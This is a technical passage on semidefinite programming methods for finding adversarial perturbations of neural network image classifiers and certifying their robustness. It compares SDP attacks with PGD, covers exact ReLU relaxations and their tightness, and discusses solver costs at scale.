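This is again the problem that has a linear term, with $r + Jc$ in place of $r$. Every sign pattern $\rho$ now gives a valid image. If $r$ is zero, the left-hand side is the squared output change, so the $2/\pi$ guarantee applies to the attacker's whole objective.

The attacker then has to run the real network on the candidates, because the linear model can't rank them reliably. A forward pass takes far less compute than solving the SDP, so it makes sense to test several draws. In the running example, a random draw has a one in three chance of landing on one of the two corners that are weaker on the real network. The chance that five draws all do so is 1 in 243.

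### The running example at two budgets

All four numbers for the example are now available, and a budget ten times larger changes the picture completely.

| | $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | $\varepsilon = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| SDP optimum | 0.0900 | 9 |
| Linearised optimum | 0.0800 | 8 |
| True optimum | 0.0774 | 1.80 |
| Recovered value | 0.0759 or 0.0774 | 0.99 or 1.76 |

At the small budget, most of the difference between the SDP's optimum and the true optimum comes from the relaxation gap. Rounding loses nothing if the attacker tests a few draws, and 0.0015 if the attacker takes a single unlucky draw.

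At $\varepsilon = 1$ the linearisation dominates. Each $\tanh$ output stays between −1 and 1, so the real squared change can never reach 2, and the linear model predicts 8. That error of 6.2 dwarfs the relaxation gap of 1. The two losses are equal at a budget of about 0.21. Below it the relaxation gap is larger, because the gap grows as $\varepsilon^2$ while the linearisation error starts out growing as $\varepsilon^4$. (The fourth power is special to $\tanh$ at zero. On a network with curvature at $x$, the error in the squared change would generally grow as $\varepsilon^3$.)

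An attack can still work when the prediction behind it is useless. At $\varepsilon = 1$, four of the six corners still achieve about 98% of the true optimum, though the other two achieve only 55%. The true optimum is no longer at a corner but near $(1, 0.62, -1)$. Small gradient steps from the corner $(1, 1, -1)$ lead there, but steps from $(1, -1, -1)$ stay at that corner because the gradient pushes every entry against its limit. So the choice of corner matters even if the attacker plans to finish with PGD.

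### An SDP attack against PGD

Awasthi and colleagues compared SDP rounding with PGD on a small network that they had trained to resist PGD. The network classified MNIST digits and had 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 1,024 ReLU units and 10 outputs.

Their SDP takes its quadratic terms from the network itself rather than from a linearisation, and it uses no Jacobian. It starts from the identity $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = (z + |z|)/2$ and the fact that $|z|$ is the largest value of $yz$ for $y$ between −1 and 1. A hidden unit that helps the attack therefore contributes a product of $y$ and a linear function of $\eta$, and the SDP lifts these products. A unit that works against the attack contributes minus an absolute value, which is already concave and can stay as it is. A negative SDP optimum is a certificate. For the rounding they use Gaussian draws, as in their quadratic method, but enlarge the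 random part of $\eta$ and shrink that of $y$ by the same factor. They have no satisfactory guarantee for this step on neural networks.

To keep the rounded perturbations within the budget $\delta$, they solved the SDP with a much smaller budget, 7% of $\delta$ when $\delta = 0.3$ and 20% when $\delta = 0.01$. They ran PGD first, then tried the SDP attack separately on the images where PGD had succeeded and those where it had failed.

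| Budget $\delta$ | Images tested | SDP attack succeeded | Mean per batch (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | PGD succeeded, 6 random batches of 50 | 297 of 300 | 49.5 (0.76) |
| 0.3 | PGD failed, 8 random batches of 100 | 244 of 800 | 30.6 (2.87) |
| 0.01 | PGD succeeded, all 138 | 138 of 138 | – |
| 0.01 | PGD failed, 100 most promising | 45 of 100 | – |

(The eight batches total 244, which gives a mean of 30.5, but the paper prints 30.6.) At $\delta = 0.3$ the SDP attack succeeded on almost every image that PGD had broken, and on about 30% of the images where PGD had failed. Awasthi and colleagues judged by eye that its perturbations were often sparser and more targeted than PGD's. The 45% in the last row isn't a rate for typical images, because they chose the 100 images with the smallest difference between the two highest outputs.

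The figures understate the SDP attack's strength in one respect, because it only targeted the runner-up class. But the experiment's design also favours it. Any second attack may succeed on images the first one missed, and PGD with more random starts might have broken some of them too. Training had also made the network resistant to PGD in particular. The result does show that PGD's failures on this network were poor evidence of its robustness.

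Later work seems not to have repeated this direct comparison, but certificates give an indirect check on PGD. *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (2020) points out that the distance between an SDP bound and the value PGD reaches is the relaxation gap plus PGD's shortfall from the true optimum, so if that distance is small, PGD came close to the optimum.

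Chiu and Zhang attacked 1,000 correctly classified MNIST images on an adversarially trained network with two hidden layers of 100 units. With an $\ell_2$ budget of 1.0, PGD failed on 774 images, and their SDP-based method certified 762 of those as robust. A better attack could therefore have succeeded on at most 12 more, or 1.6% of PGD's failures. At a budget of 1.5, the maximum is 60 of 471, or 13%. On an ordinarily trained network with a budget of 0.7, it is 104 of 485, or 21%.

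All of these are below the 30% that Awasthi and colleagues' attack actually broke. The results don't contradict each other, because the networks, norms and budgets differ. But they suggest that an SDP attack helps most at large budgets, and very little on small, adversarially trained networks when the budget is modest.

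## Semidefinite bounds that keep the network's nonlinearity

The attacker's SDP uses the Jacobian at $x$, so its bound holds only for the linear model. An SDP can certify the real network in two ways. One is to bound the gradient at every point within the perturbation budget instead of at $x$ alone. The other is to keep the activation functions as constraints, so nothing has to be linearised.

### Bounding the gradient over the whole budget

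Let $F$ be the score of a wrong class minus the score of the correct one, so that an attack succeeds when $F$ is positive. The change in $F$ between $x$ and $x+\eta$ is the integral of the gradient along the straight line between them. By Hölder's inequality, under an $\ell_\infty$ budget,

$$F(x+\eta) \;\le\; F(x) + \varepsilon \max_{\|\eta'\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \|\nabla F(x+\eta')\|_1 .$$

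The linearised attack has the same formula with the gradient at $x$. The maximum over the budget is hard to compute in general, but Raghunathan and colleagues found a tractable bound for networks with one hidden layer. There $F(x) = v^{\top}\phi(Wx)$, where $v$ is the difference between the two classes' output weights, and the gradient is $W^{\top}\mathrm{Diag}(v)\,s$, where $s$ holds the slopes of the $m$ hidden units. ReLU and $\tanh$ both have slopes between 0 and 1. The bound lets each slope take any value in that range, whether or not some input within the budget produces it. Since the $\ell_1$ norm of a vector is its largest inner product with a vector $\rho$ whose entries lie between −1 and 1,

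$$\max_{\eta'}\|\nabla F(x+\eta')\|_1 \;\le\; \max_{s\in[0,1]^m,\;\rho\in[-1,1]^n}\; \rho^{\top}W^{\top}\mathrm{Diag}(v)\,s .$$

This is a quadratic problem over a box, much like the attacker's. Writing $s = (\mathbf{1}+\sigma)/2$ puts every variable between −1 and 1. With $y = (1, \rho, \sigma)$, the objective is $\tfrac14 y^{\top}My$, where

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & v^{\top}W & 0\\ W^{\top}v & 0 & W^{\top}\mathrm{Diag}(v)\\ 0 & \mathrm{Diag}(v)W & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

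(The matrix printed in the paper pairs the constant 1 with $\sigma$ instead of $\rho$, which does not reproduce the objective.) Lifting $yy^{\top}$ to a matrix $P$ and dropping the rank condition gives the certificate:

$$F(x+\eta) \;\le\; F(x) + \frac{\varepsilon}{4}\max_{P\succeq 0,\;P_{ii}\le 1}\mathrm{tr}(MP).$$

$M$ has a zero diagonal, so it isn't positive semidefinite and Nesterov's $2/\pi$ guarantee does not apply. But $M$ links $\rho$ only to the other entries of $y$, and for problems with this structure, the SDP's optimum is within 79% of the exact one by Grothendieck's inequality. Because $M$ depends only on the weights, one SDP per pair of classes works for every image.

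In the two-class version of the running example, the attack starts at zero, where the slope of $\tanh$ is largest. The gradient at $x$ therefore has the largest $\ell_1$ norm of any gradient, $\|g\|_1 \approx 3.86$, so $\varepsilon\|g\|_1 < L(x,0)$ proves that the class cannot change. No perturbation below 0.0776 changes the class, while DeepFool's lengthened perturbation of 0.0792 does. The semidefinite step raises 3.86 by only about 0.2%. At an input where the units are less steep, the largest gradient norm within the budget would exceed the norm at $x$.

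On ordinary networks the bound is usually much looser, mainly because the slopes are free. A network may have small gradients near real images and large ones elsewhere, and the bound includes the large ones. Raghunathan and colleagues therefore trained a network to make the bound small, using the bound's dual form. Their MNIST network had 500 hidden units and a test error of 4.2%. The certificate guarantees that no attack with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ can raise the error above 35%, and PGD raised it to about 15%. A network of the same shape trained against PGD had an error of only 11% under attack, but its certified bound on the error was far higher.

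### Writing ReLU exactly as quadratic constraints

The second certificate comes from Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*. It rests on the fact that a ReLU unit with input $t$ and output $z = \max(t,0)$ satisfies

$$z \ge t, \qquad z \ge 0, \qquad z(z-t) = 0,$$

and that no other $z$ does. The equation forces $z$ to be either 0 or $t$, and the inequalities pick the larger. For a network with one hidden layer, an input range $l_j \le \tilde x_j \le u_j$ and $\tilde x = x + \eta$, the worst case is the optimum of a QCQP:

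$$\max_{\tilde x,\,z}\; v^{\top}z \quad\text{subject to}\quad z \ge 0,\;\; z \ge W\tilde x,\;\; z_i^2 = z_i\,(W\tilde x)_i,\;\; (\tilde x_j - l_j)(\tilde x_j - u_j)\le 0 .$$

The formulation is exact so far. Lifting the vector $(1, \tilde x, z)$ to a matrix makes every constraint linear, and dropping the rank condition leaves an SDP. Dropping that condition is the only approximation, so the SDP's optimum is an upper bound on the real network's worst case. In a deeper network, each layer adds the same three constraints, with the previous layer's outputs in place of $\tilde x$.

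The geometry of one unit shows how much the missing rank condition costs. A positive semidefinite matrix is a table of inner products, so we can replace the numbers 1, $t$ and $z$ with vectors $\vec e$, $\vec t$ and $\vec z$, where $\vec e$ has length 1. The number $t$ becomes the component of $\vec t$ along $\vec e$, and the entry that stands in for $t^2$, written $T$ here, becomes $\|\vec t\|^2$. The equation $z(z-t)=0$ now requires $\vec z$ to be perpendicular to $\vec z - \vec t$, which puts the tip of $\vec z$ on the sphere with diameter $\vec t$. The furthest it can reach along $\vec e$ is

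$$z \;\le\; \frac{t + \sqrt{T}}{2}.$$

If $T = t^2$, the right-hand side is $\max(t,0)$ and the unit is exact. A larger $T$ allows outputs that the real unit cannot produce, so limiting $T$ matters at every layer, not only at the input. Raghunathan and colleagues compute a crude range for each activation with interval arithmetic and add it as a quadratic constraint. These constraints are redundant in the QCQP, but without them the SDP left more than 90% of images uncertified.

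### Why the SDP can beat linear programming

The main alternative at the time was a linear program (LP), which treats each unit separately. If a unit's input $t$ ranges from $a < 0$ to $b > 0$, the LP allows any output that is at least 0 and at least $t$, and that lies on or below the straight line joining $(a, 0)$ to $(b, b)$. For a single unit, the LP is never looser than the SDP. For example, with a range from −1 to 3, the SDP allows outputs up to 0.87 at $t = 0$, while the LP allows outputs up to 0.75.

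The order reverses when several units share inputs. Raghunathan and colleagues give an example with two inputs between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, hidden units $z_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$ and $z_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, and the objective $z_1 + z_2$. The true maximum is $2\varepsilon$. The LP allows each unit to reach $(t+2\varepsilon)/2$, where $t$ is the input to its ReLU, regardless of the other unit's value, so their sum reaches $3\varepsilon$ at $x = (\varepsilon, 0)$.

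The SDP limits the two units jointly. The entries standing in for $(x_1+x_2)^2$ and $(x_1-x_2)^2$ add up to twice those for $x_1^2 + x_2^2$, so they total at most $4\varepsilon^2$ and cannot both reach that value. The SDP's maximum is therefore $(1+\sqrt2)\varepsilon \approx 2.41\varepsilon$.

The SDP's advantage over the LP can grow with the size of the network. One example is a network with $n$ inputs and $m$ hidden units whose weights are random signs (±1), where the input is zero, the budget is 1 and the objective is the sum of all hidden outputs. In the LP, every unit can output $n/2$ at once, so the bound is at least $mn/2$. With high probability, the SDP's bound is at most a constant times $m\sqrt n + n\sqrt m$. If $m = n$, the LP's bound is looser by a factor that grows like $\sqrt n$. Trained weights are not random signs, so this example does not predict the gap on a real classifier.

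Raghunathan and colleagues compared the bounds on three MNIST networks trained with other methods. Two had a single hidden layer of 500 units, and the third had hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 units. The table gives percentages of 1,000 test images at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The PGD row gives the error under attack, and the other rows give the percentage each method failed to certify.

| | Trained on the gradient bound | Trained on an LP bound | Trained against PGD |
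|---|---|---|---|
| PGD attack | 15% | 18% | 9% |
| SDP with exact ReLU constraints | 20% | 20% | 18% |
| LP | 97% | 22% | 100% |
| Gradient bound | 35% | 93% | not applicable |

The LP and the gradient bound were useful only on the networks trained for them. The LP is exact when no unit switches on or off within the budget. On a typical image, 20% of the hidden units switched in the network trained for the LP, compared with 75% in the one trained for the gradient bound. The new SDP beat both methods, even on the networks trained for them.

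The SDP also gave a meaningful certificate for the network trained against PGD, where the LP certified nothing. The true worst-case error of that network lies between 9% and 18%. For the images the SDP failed to certify, the correct class still led by 1.2 on average after PGD, compared with 4.5 for the certified images. A stronger attack may therefore succeed on some of the uncertified images, in which case it would be correct not to certify them.

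### A geometric test for exactness

Zhang (2020), in *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, asks when the lifted matrix has rank one and the bound is therefore exact. The analysis covers two minimum-norm problems with the $\ell_2$ norm:

- Problem A looks for the smallest change that brings a chosen wrong class level with the correct one.
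- Problem B looks for the smallest change that brings the last hidden layer's activations within a distance $R$ of a target $\hat z$.

If the ball of radius $R$ around the target lies entirely on the wrong side of the decision boundary, every solution of B is a successful attack, though it may not be the smallest. As $R$ grows and the centre of the ball moves away, the ball becomes a half-space and B becomes A. The favourable theorems are about B, whose exact solutions give attacks rather than certificates.

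For one ReLU unit with original input $\hat x$, problem B asks for the nearest $x$ with $|\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \hat z| \le R$. In the SDP, $x$ becomes a vector $\vec x$. The best $\vec z$ lies on the sphere with diameter $\vec x$, at a distance of $\|\hat z\vec e - \vec x/2\| - \|\vec x\|/2$ from the target. Requiring this to be at most $R$ gives

$$\|\vec x - 2\hat z\,\vec e\| - \|\vec x\| \;\le\; 2R .$$

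Points whose distances to two fixed points differ by a constant form a hyperbola. Here the fixed points, called foci, are the origin and $2\hat z\vec e$. The SDP finds the point of this region nearest to $\hat x\vec e$, and the relaxation is exact if that point lies on the axis through $\vec e$.

The hyperbola curves around the starting point like a bowl, and the true solution is at its tip, $(\hat z - R)\vec e$. If the start is close to the tip, the tip is the nearest point. Once the start is further away than the radius of curvature at the tip, the sides of the bowl are nearer. For $\hat z > R$, Zhang's condition for exactness is

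$$\hat z - \hat x < \frac{\hat z^2}{R}.$$

With $\hat x = -1$ and $\hat z = 1$, the relaxation is exact for $R$ below 0.5 and loose from 0.5 up to 1. At $R = 0.8$ the input has to rise from −1 to 0.2, a distance of 1.2, but the SDP gives 1.04. The input recovered from the SDP's matrix is −0.28, where the unit outputs 0 and misses the target.

For a whole hidden layer, Zhang proves exactness when every target activation is positive, $R$ is small compared with the smallest of them, and the original input isn't too far from the target. Targets taken from real images will usually contain zeros, so the theorem rarely applies to them, but the experiments suggest that exactness is more common than the theorem guarantees. Zhang used the activations of one MNIST image as the target for another and solved 1,000 such problems for each setting. With a convolutional network, the success rate reached 100%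 for one layer and was 0% for two or more. With one layer, failures were most likely at intermediate values of $R$, as in the one-unit case.

### Why a second layer breaks it

Applying a second ReLU to the output of a first one changes nothing, since $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x)) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, but the SDP for the two-layer version is weaker. With one layer, $\vec z$ must lie in a ball around the target, and the point of the ball nearest the origin is on the axis. With two layers, the output of the first unit only has to satisfy the hyperbola condition, and the hyperbola has points off the axis that are almost as close to the origin as its tip. Moving off the axis then adds little length and brings the solution closer to the original input.

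With $\hat x = -1$, $\hat z = 1$ and $R = 0.3$, the true distance is 1.70, and the one-layer SDP gives exactly that. The two-layer SDP gives 1.61 and, for this input and target, is loose at every $R$ between 0 and 1. Zhang's relaxation leaves out the range constraints on intermediate activations. Adding them would tighten it somewhat.

The relaxation of problem A was loose on most networks but could still produce good attacks. Zhang approximated problem A by problem B on a network with one hidden layer of 50 units. The SDP was exact for $R$ between 0.07 and 0.4 and above 60. For $R$ between 0.4 and 60, the recovered input missed the target ball but always caused a misclassification.

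### Exactness results from 2025 and 2026

In *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks*, Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2025) study DeepSDP, which uses the same ReLU constraints to bound a network's outputs over a set of inputs. For one unit with an interval of inputs, they prove that the relaxation is exact if the interval's midpoint is at or above the point where the unit switches on. Some such condition is necessary because, with inputs from −10 to 1, the unit's largest output is 1 but the formula $(t+\sqrt T)/2$ gives an upper bound of 1.68. The midpoint condition is stricter than necessary, since the formula is exact whenever the negative part of the interval is at most three times as long as the positive part.

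The paper also contains a theorem for a whole layer whose inputs lie in a Euclidean ball, but the theorem can't hold as stated. A counterexample is a layer of three units whose weight vectors have length 1 and point 120 degrees apart, like the columns of the running example's Jacobian, with inputs that fill the unit disc. The three outputs add up to at most 1, but the SDP allows a sum of 1.06 by treating the input as a random point with mean zero and equal variance in every direction.

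An order-2 sum-of-squares relaxation is stronger and can close some of these gaps. It lifts products of up to four variables, whereas the SDPs so far lift products of two. In dual form, it proves that $\gamma$ is an upper bound by writing $\gamma$ minus the objective as a sum of squares, plus squares multiplied by the inequality constraints, plus polynomials multiplied by the equations, with no term above degree four. At any feasible point, each of these terms is nonnegative or zero, so the objective can't exceed $\gamma$. The matrix has one row for each product of at most two variables, which is about 826,000 rows for a network with 784 inputs and 500 hidden units.

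Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2026), in *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification*, avoid the large matrix by splitting the problem into blocks. They first remove every unit whose sign the input range already decides. If each remaining unit shares inputs with at most one other, the problem separates into single units and pairs. They prove that the order-2 relaxation is exact under three further conditions:

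- The shared inputs affect both units of a pair through a single weighted sum.
- Each unit can still be on or off after the shared inputs are fixed.
- The objective depends on a pair's inputs only through the same weighted sums as the units do.

These conditions are narrow. The pair $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ violates the condition on shared inputs, because the two units depend on $x_1$ and $x_2$ through different sums. In a fully connected image classifier, the undecided units typically all share the same inputs. The theorem is mostly valuable as a step beyond the authors' earlier result for layers in which undecided units share no inputs.

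### Networks that are quadratic in their input

Exactness is much easier if the activation is itself quadratic. Kuelbs, Lall and Pilanci (2024), in *Adversarial Training of Polynomial and ReLU Activation Networks via Convex Optimization*, use $0.09t^2 + 0.5t + 0.47$, a least-squares fit to ReLU. With one hidden layer, the output is then a quadratic function of the input,

$$f(x) = x^{\top}Ax + b^{\top}x + c ,$$

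where $A$ may have eigenvalues of both signs. Suppose that $f(x) > 0$ and the attacker wants the smallest $\ell_2$ perturbation with $f(x+\eta) \le 0$. This is a quadratic objective with one quadratic constraint, so the S-lemma applies, provided that $f$ is negative somewhere. The squared distance to the decision boundary is the largest $w$ for which some $y \ge 0$ satisfies

$$\begin{pmatrix} I + yA & y\,(Ax + \tfrac12 b)\\ y\,(Ax + \tfrac12 b)^{\top} & y\,f(x) - w\end{pmatrix} \succeq 0 .$$

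The reason is that multiplying the matrix on both sides by $(\eta, 1)$ gives $\|\eta\|_2^2 - w + y f(x+\eta)$. If this is never negative, any $\eta$ that crosses the boundary has squared length at least $w$. The lemma guarantees that the best $w$ is exact. The matrix has only one more row than there are inputs, however many hidden units the network has.

Kuelbs and colleagues use the same fact in training. The worst score within an $\ell_2$ ball has an exact semidefinite form, so adversarial training of a sufficiently wide network becomes a convex problem with the same optimum. On a breast cancer dataset, the network trained this way classified 76% of test cases correctly under an FGSM attack of size 0.9, against 15% for a network trained without the worst-case term.

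This exactness holds only in limited settings. The S-lemma doesn't apply under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, and a second hidden layer with the same activation makes the output a polynomial of degree four. Kuelbs and colleagues retrained the last two layers of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, but the $\ell_2$ ball there surrounds the features entering those layers, so the exact distance is between feature vectors, not images.

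### When the allowed perturbations also need relaxing

In every case so far, the budget was convex and the network caused the difficulty. In a patch attack, the budget also causes difficulty because it is not convex. The attacker chooses where to put one small square and may change its pixels by any amount. The allowed perturbations therefore form a union of boxes, one per position, and a mixture of two patches in different places is not a patch.

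An exact description of the patch's position adds a variable $b_k$ for each position $k$, with $b_k^2 = b_k$ and $\sum_k b_k = 1$, so that exactly one $b_k$ equals 1. A pixel may change only if it lies in a patch whose $b_k$ is 1. These conditions are quadratic, so they fit into the same lifted matrix as the ReLU constraints. Dropping the rank condition relaxes both the choice of position and the network constraints. The $b_k$ can then be fractions, and the relaxed perturbation may spread over several positions, with proportionally smaller changes in each.

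The linearised quadratic attack has a convex objective, so some single patch is always at least as good as any mixture of patches. If each patch is a single input, the mixtures form the $\ell_1$ ball, where the best attack already changed only one input.

A real network's score need not be convex. For example, $x_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ equals the smaller of $x_1$ and $x_2$. An attacker who starts from zero and can change only one input, by up to 1, cannot raise this score, but the mixture $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ of the attacks $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ raises it to $\tfrac12$. A certificate based on mixtures would therefore be loose here even if it treated the ReLU unit exactly.

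### The linearised and exact routes compared

| | Linearised SDP | Gradient bound | SDP with exact ReLU constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rows in the matrix | inputs | inputs + hidden units + 1 | inputs + all hidden units + 1 |
| Activations | any with a usable slope | slopes in a known range | ReLU |
| Depth | any | one hidden layer | any |
| Separate SDP for each | image | pair of classes | image and wrong class |
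| What the bound covers | linear model at $x$ | real network | real network |

For small networks, the exact SDP's matrix is not much larger than the linearised one's. For the MNIST network trained against PGD, the exact matrix has 1,135 rows and the linearised one has 784. The difference is far greater for convolutional networks, which can have many times more neurons than pixels. The exact SDP also needs constraints linking every neuron to its inputs, while the linearised SDP has one simple constraint per pixel.

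The exact route also works for regression networks. Its lifted matrix contains the products $z_iz_j$ of the last hidden layer's activations, so the squared change in the network's output is linear in the matrix. But the route requires activation functions that a finite number of polynomial constraints can describe, which rules out the $\tanh$ of the running example.

Nesterov's $2/\pi$ guarantee for random signs in the linear model gives the linearised approach one clear advantage for finding attacks. The exact SDP has no comparable guarantee for a rounded perturbation, and the input read directly from its matrix varies in quality. In the example with two hidden units, the SDP's bound is 21% too high, but the recovered input $(\varepsilon, 0)$ achieves the true maximum of $2\varepsilon$. In Zhang's one-unit problem at $R = 0.8$, the recovered input fails altogether.

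## The cost of solving these programs at scale

The SDP in the running example has six unknowns. For an ImageNet photograph it would have 11 billion, so an attacker using the method on real images needs a different kind of solver. Most of the progress on such solvers has come from research on certification, and only some of it applies to the linearised attack.

### Counting the unknowns and the operations

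General-purpose software solves SDPs with interior-point methods, which move towards the optimum through the inside of the allowed set and solve a system of linear equations at every step. Balda and colleagues quote a computational complexity of order $n^6$ for $n$ inputs. The exponent is 6 because these methods treat every entry of $X$ as a separate unknown. There are about $n^2/2$ unknowns, and solving $N$ linear equations takes on the order of $N^3$ operations.

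This count overestimates the work needed to solve the attacker's SDP. The dual has only one weight per input, so a solver that exploits this solves $n$ equations at each step. It also factors a few $n \times n$ matrices. Both tasks take on the order of $n^3$ operations.

| Input | $n$ | Distinct entries in $X$ | $n^3$ | $n^6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 307,720 | $4.8\times10^{8}$ | $2.3\times10^{17}$ |
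| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 4.7 million | $2.9\times10^{10}$ | $8.4\times10^{20}$ |
| ImageNet (224 × 224) | 150,528 | 11.3 billion | $3.4\times10^{15}$ | $1.2\times10^{31}$ |

A desktop computer can handle the CIFAR-10 problem, which takes a few dozen steps of order $n^3$ each. The ImageNet problem is still too large, because a single copy of $X$ in double precision takes up 181 gigabytes and the solver needs several.

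Certification papers also quote the higher figures. Chiu and Zhang give $n^6$ as the worst case for the commercial solver MOSEK and regard a matrix with 986 rows as close to its limit. *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* adds a memory requirement of order $n^4$, or about 10 petabytes for a network with 10,000 activations. But the same paper reports a running time of 25 minutes on four processor cores for networks with about 1,000 activations. A method that needed $n^6$ operations would take days to complete a single step on networks of that size.

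### Using the Jacobian without storing it

The Jacobian can be a problem before the SDP even starts. An autoencoder for colour images of 680 × 480 pixels has almost a million inputs and as many outputs. Balda and colleagues put the size of its Jacobian at about $8\cdot10^{11}$ entries, which would take more than 3 terabytes at four bytes each. (A classifier with ten outputs has no such problem, since its Jacobian has only ten rows.)

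Many algorithms only need the product of $Q = J^{\top}J$ with a vector $v$. Since $J$ is a product of weight matrices and slopes, one can compute $Jv$ by multiplying $v$ by the first layer's weights, then by its slopes, and so on through the network. Multiplying the result by $J^{\top}$ uses the same factors, transposed and in reverse order, which is backpropagation. Computing $Qv$ therefore takes about as much work as one or two gradient evaluations, and most of the memory is used for the network's weights and activations.

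Balda and colleagues avoided storing $J$ by falling back on the linear attack from a random starting point. The $\ell_2$ attack needs only the top eigenvector of $J^{\top}J$, though they thought even this attack would need a full eigenvalue decomposition. One can find the top eigenvector by repeatedly multiplying a vector by $Q$ and rescaling it. Interior-point methods can't work this way because they factor whole matrices.

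### A thin factor in place of the matrix

Burer and Monteiro proposed in 2003 to write $X = VV^{\top}$, where $V$ has $n$ rows but only $r$ columns. The attacker's SDP becomes

$$\max_{V}\; \|JV\|_F^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|v_i\|_2 \le \varepsilon \text{ for every row } v_i .$$

Writing the matrix variable as $VV^{\top}$ removes the positive semidefinite constraint, because every matrix of this form satisfies it. If $V$ has one column ($r = 1$), this is the original problem of finding a single perturbation. With more columns, $V$ holds $r$ perturbations whose squared entries at each input coordinate add up to at most $\varepsilon^2$. For a CIFAR-10 image, ten columns give 30,720 unknowns, compared with 4.7 million for the full matrix.

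The problem in $V$ is no longer convex, so a solver may stop at a local optimum. Chiu and Zhang show how to tell whether it has, using the multipliers that the solver computes along with its solution. In the attacker's problem, each row of $QV$ is a multiple of the same row of $V$ where the solver stops, and these multiples are the multipliers, which serve as dual weights $d_i$. If $\mathrm{Diag}(d) - Q$ has no negative eigenvalue, $V$ is globally optimal. Otherwise, an eigenvector for a negative eigenvalue can be used to fill an extra column of $V$ so that the objective rises.

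In the running example with $r = 1$, a solver may stop at $(0.1, -0.1, -0.1)$, where the objective is 0.08. The weights there are 4, 2 and 2, and $\mathrm{Diag}(d) - Q$ has the eigenvalue −1 with eigenvector $(0, 1, -1)$. Adding 1 to every weight removes the negative eigenvalue and gives a valid but loose bound of 0.11. The eigenvector also gives a direction for the new column, with the second and third inputs moving in opposite directions. Following it leads to the rank-two matrix $X^*$ and the weights 3, 3 and 3, which prove that $X^*$ is optimal.

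Chiu and Zhang applied the method to the exact ReLU encoding, where their theorems also require that no hidden unit sits exactly at its switching point. They never needed more than ten columns to reduce the remaining error to about $10^{-8}$. But a guarantee may require on the order of $\sqrt n$ columns, and counterexamples exist just below the threshold. For the attacker's CIFAR-10 problem, that means about 78 columns, or 240,000 unknowns, which is still only a twentieth of the number in the full matrix.

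The semidefinite programming solver took 47 seconds per image on a laptop and certified 762 of the 1,000 MNIST images at an $\ell_2$ budget of 1.0. The tightest linear program took 8 seconds per image and certified 209. α,β-CROWN, a verifier that bounds a network's outputs and repeatedly splits the hard cases, took 24 seconds per image and certified 672. It won the 2021 and 2022 verification competitions.

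### Solving only the dual

The attacker can instead drop the matrix and improve the dual weights step by step. In the version of the dual that accepts any vector $c$, let $u$ be the top eigenvector of $Q - \mathrm{Diag}(c)$, scaled to length 1. While the largest eigenvalue and the entries of $c$ are positive, the bound falls if the attacker raises $c_i$ where $u_i^2$ exceeds $1/n$ and lowers it elsewhere. The Lanczos algorithm, a faster method related to repeated multiplication, finds $u$ using $Q$ only to multiply vectors.

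The 2020 paper on memory-efficient semidefinite programming introduced a solver of this kind, SDP-FO, for the exact ReLU encoding. Its memory use grows only linearly with the number of activations, and it can stop at any time with a valid bound. However, Lanczos approaches the extreme eigenvalue from inside the spectrum, so a bound based on its estimate could be slightly too optimistic. The researchers therefore computed the final eigenvalue exactly, which took five minutes on a large convolutional network, compared with 0.2 seconds for each Lanczos iteration.

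SDP-FO certified 87.8% of MNIST images at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ on an adversarially trained convolutional network with about 10,000 activations, where a linear program certified 0.4%. On a CIFAR-10 network with about 20,000 activations, it certified 32.8% of images at $\varepsilon = 2/255$, while 64.0% were still classified correctly under a PGD attack. Each image took up to three hours on a GPU. The gap between the share certified and the share classified correctly under PGD grew with the size of the network, and the researchers concluded that larger networks would need a better formulation or optimiser.

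The solver also handles quadratic objectives, so it can certify regression networks. For a decoder that generates digits from a short code, the solver's bound on the number of robust codes was close to PGD's for perturbations of up to 0.1 standard deviations of the code.

For an attacker, the drawback of SDP-FO is that it returns only weights, so there is no matrix $X$ to round. The columns of the optimal $X$ lie in the span of the eigenvectors of $\mathrm{Diag}(d) - Q$ with eigenvalue zero, but a solver that stops early finds these eigenvectors only approximately.

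### Splitting the problem by layer and merging it by class

In the exact ReLU encoding, each constraint links a layer only to the one before it, so products of activations from non-adjacent layers never appear. The solver can therefore replace the one large matrix with a smaller matrix for each pair of neighbouring layers and require these matrices to agree where they overlap. The relaxation stays equally tight, because one can always fill in the missing products so that the full matrix is positive semidefinite.

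*Fast SDP certification of neural networks* (Boyer, Rambour and colleagues, 2026) reports times for the older methods on two fully connected MNIST networks. On the smaller network, 9x100, the undivided SDP took 6,717 seconds per image and a layer-based version took 559. On the wider 9x200, the undivided SDP took 48,817 seconds per image and the layer-based version took 906.

Their own contribution is to merge the SDPs for different wrong classes. An ordinary certificate needs one SDP per wrong class, or 99 per image on CIFAR-100. They add a variable $\beta_j$ for every wrong class, require exactly one $\beta_j$ to equal 1, and optimise over these variables to find the most dangerous class. Relaxing the $\beta_j$ along with the rest of the problem leaves a single SDP. They also remove units that stay on for every allowed input, replacing each with the linear expression it computes. This weakens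 some constraints, because the substitution creates products between distant layers that the small matrices don't contain.

On a CIFAR-100 network, the merged SDP took 2,091 seconds per image, while the layer-based method took 72,136 seconds on the one image tested. The network classified only 139 of 1,000 images correctly, and the merged SDP certified 121 of those at $\varepsilon = 0.001$. Merging offered less benefit with ten classes. On 9x200, it raised the number of certified images from 56 to 71 out of 100 but took more than five times as long as the layer-based method. On 9x100, it was ten times slower and certified only 25 of 96 images, compared with 41 for the layer-based method.

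### Semidefinite bounds without a semidefinite solver

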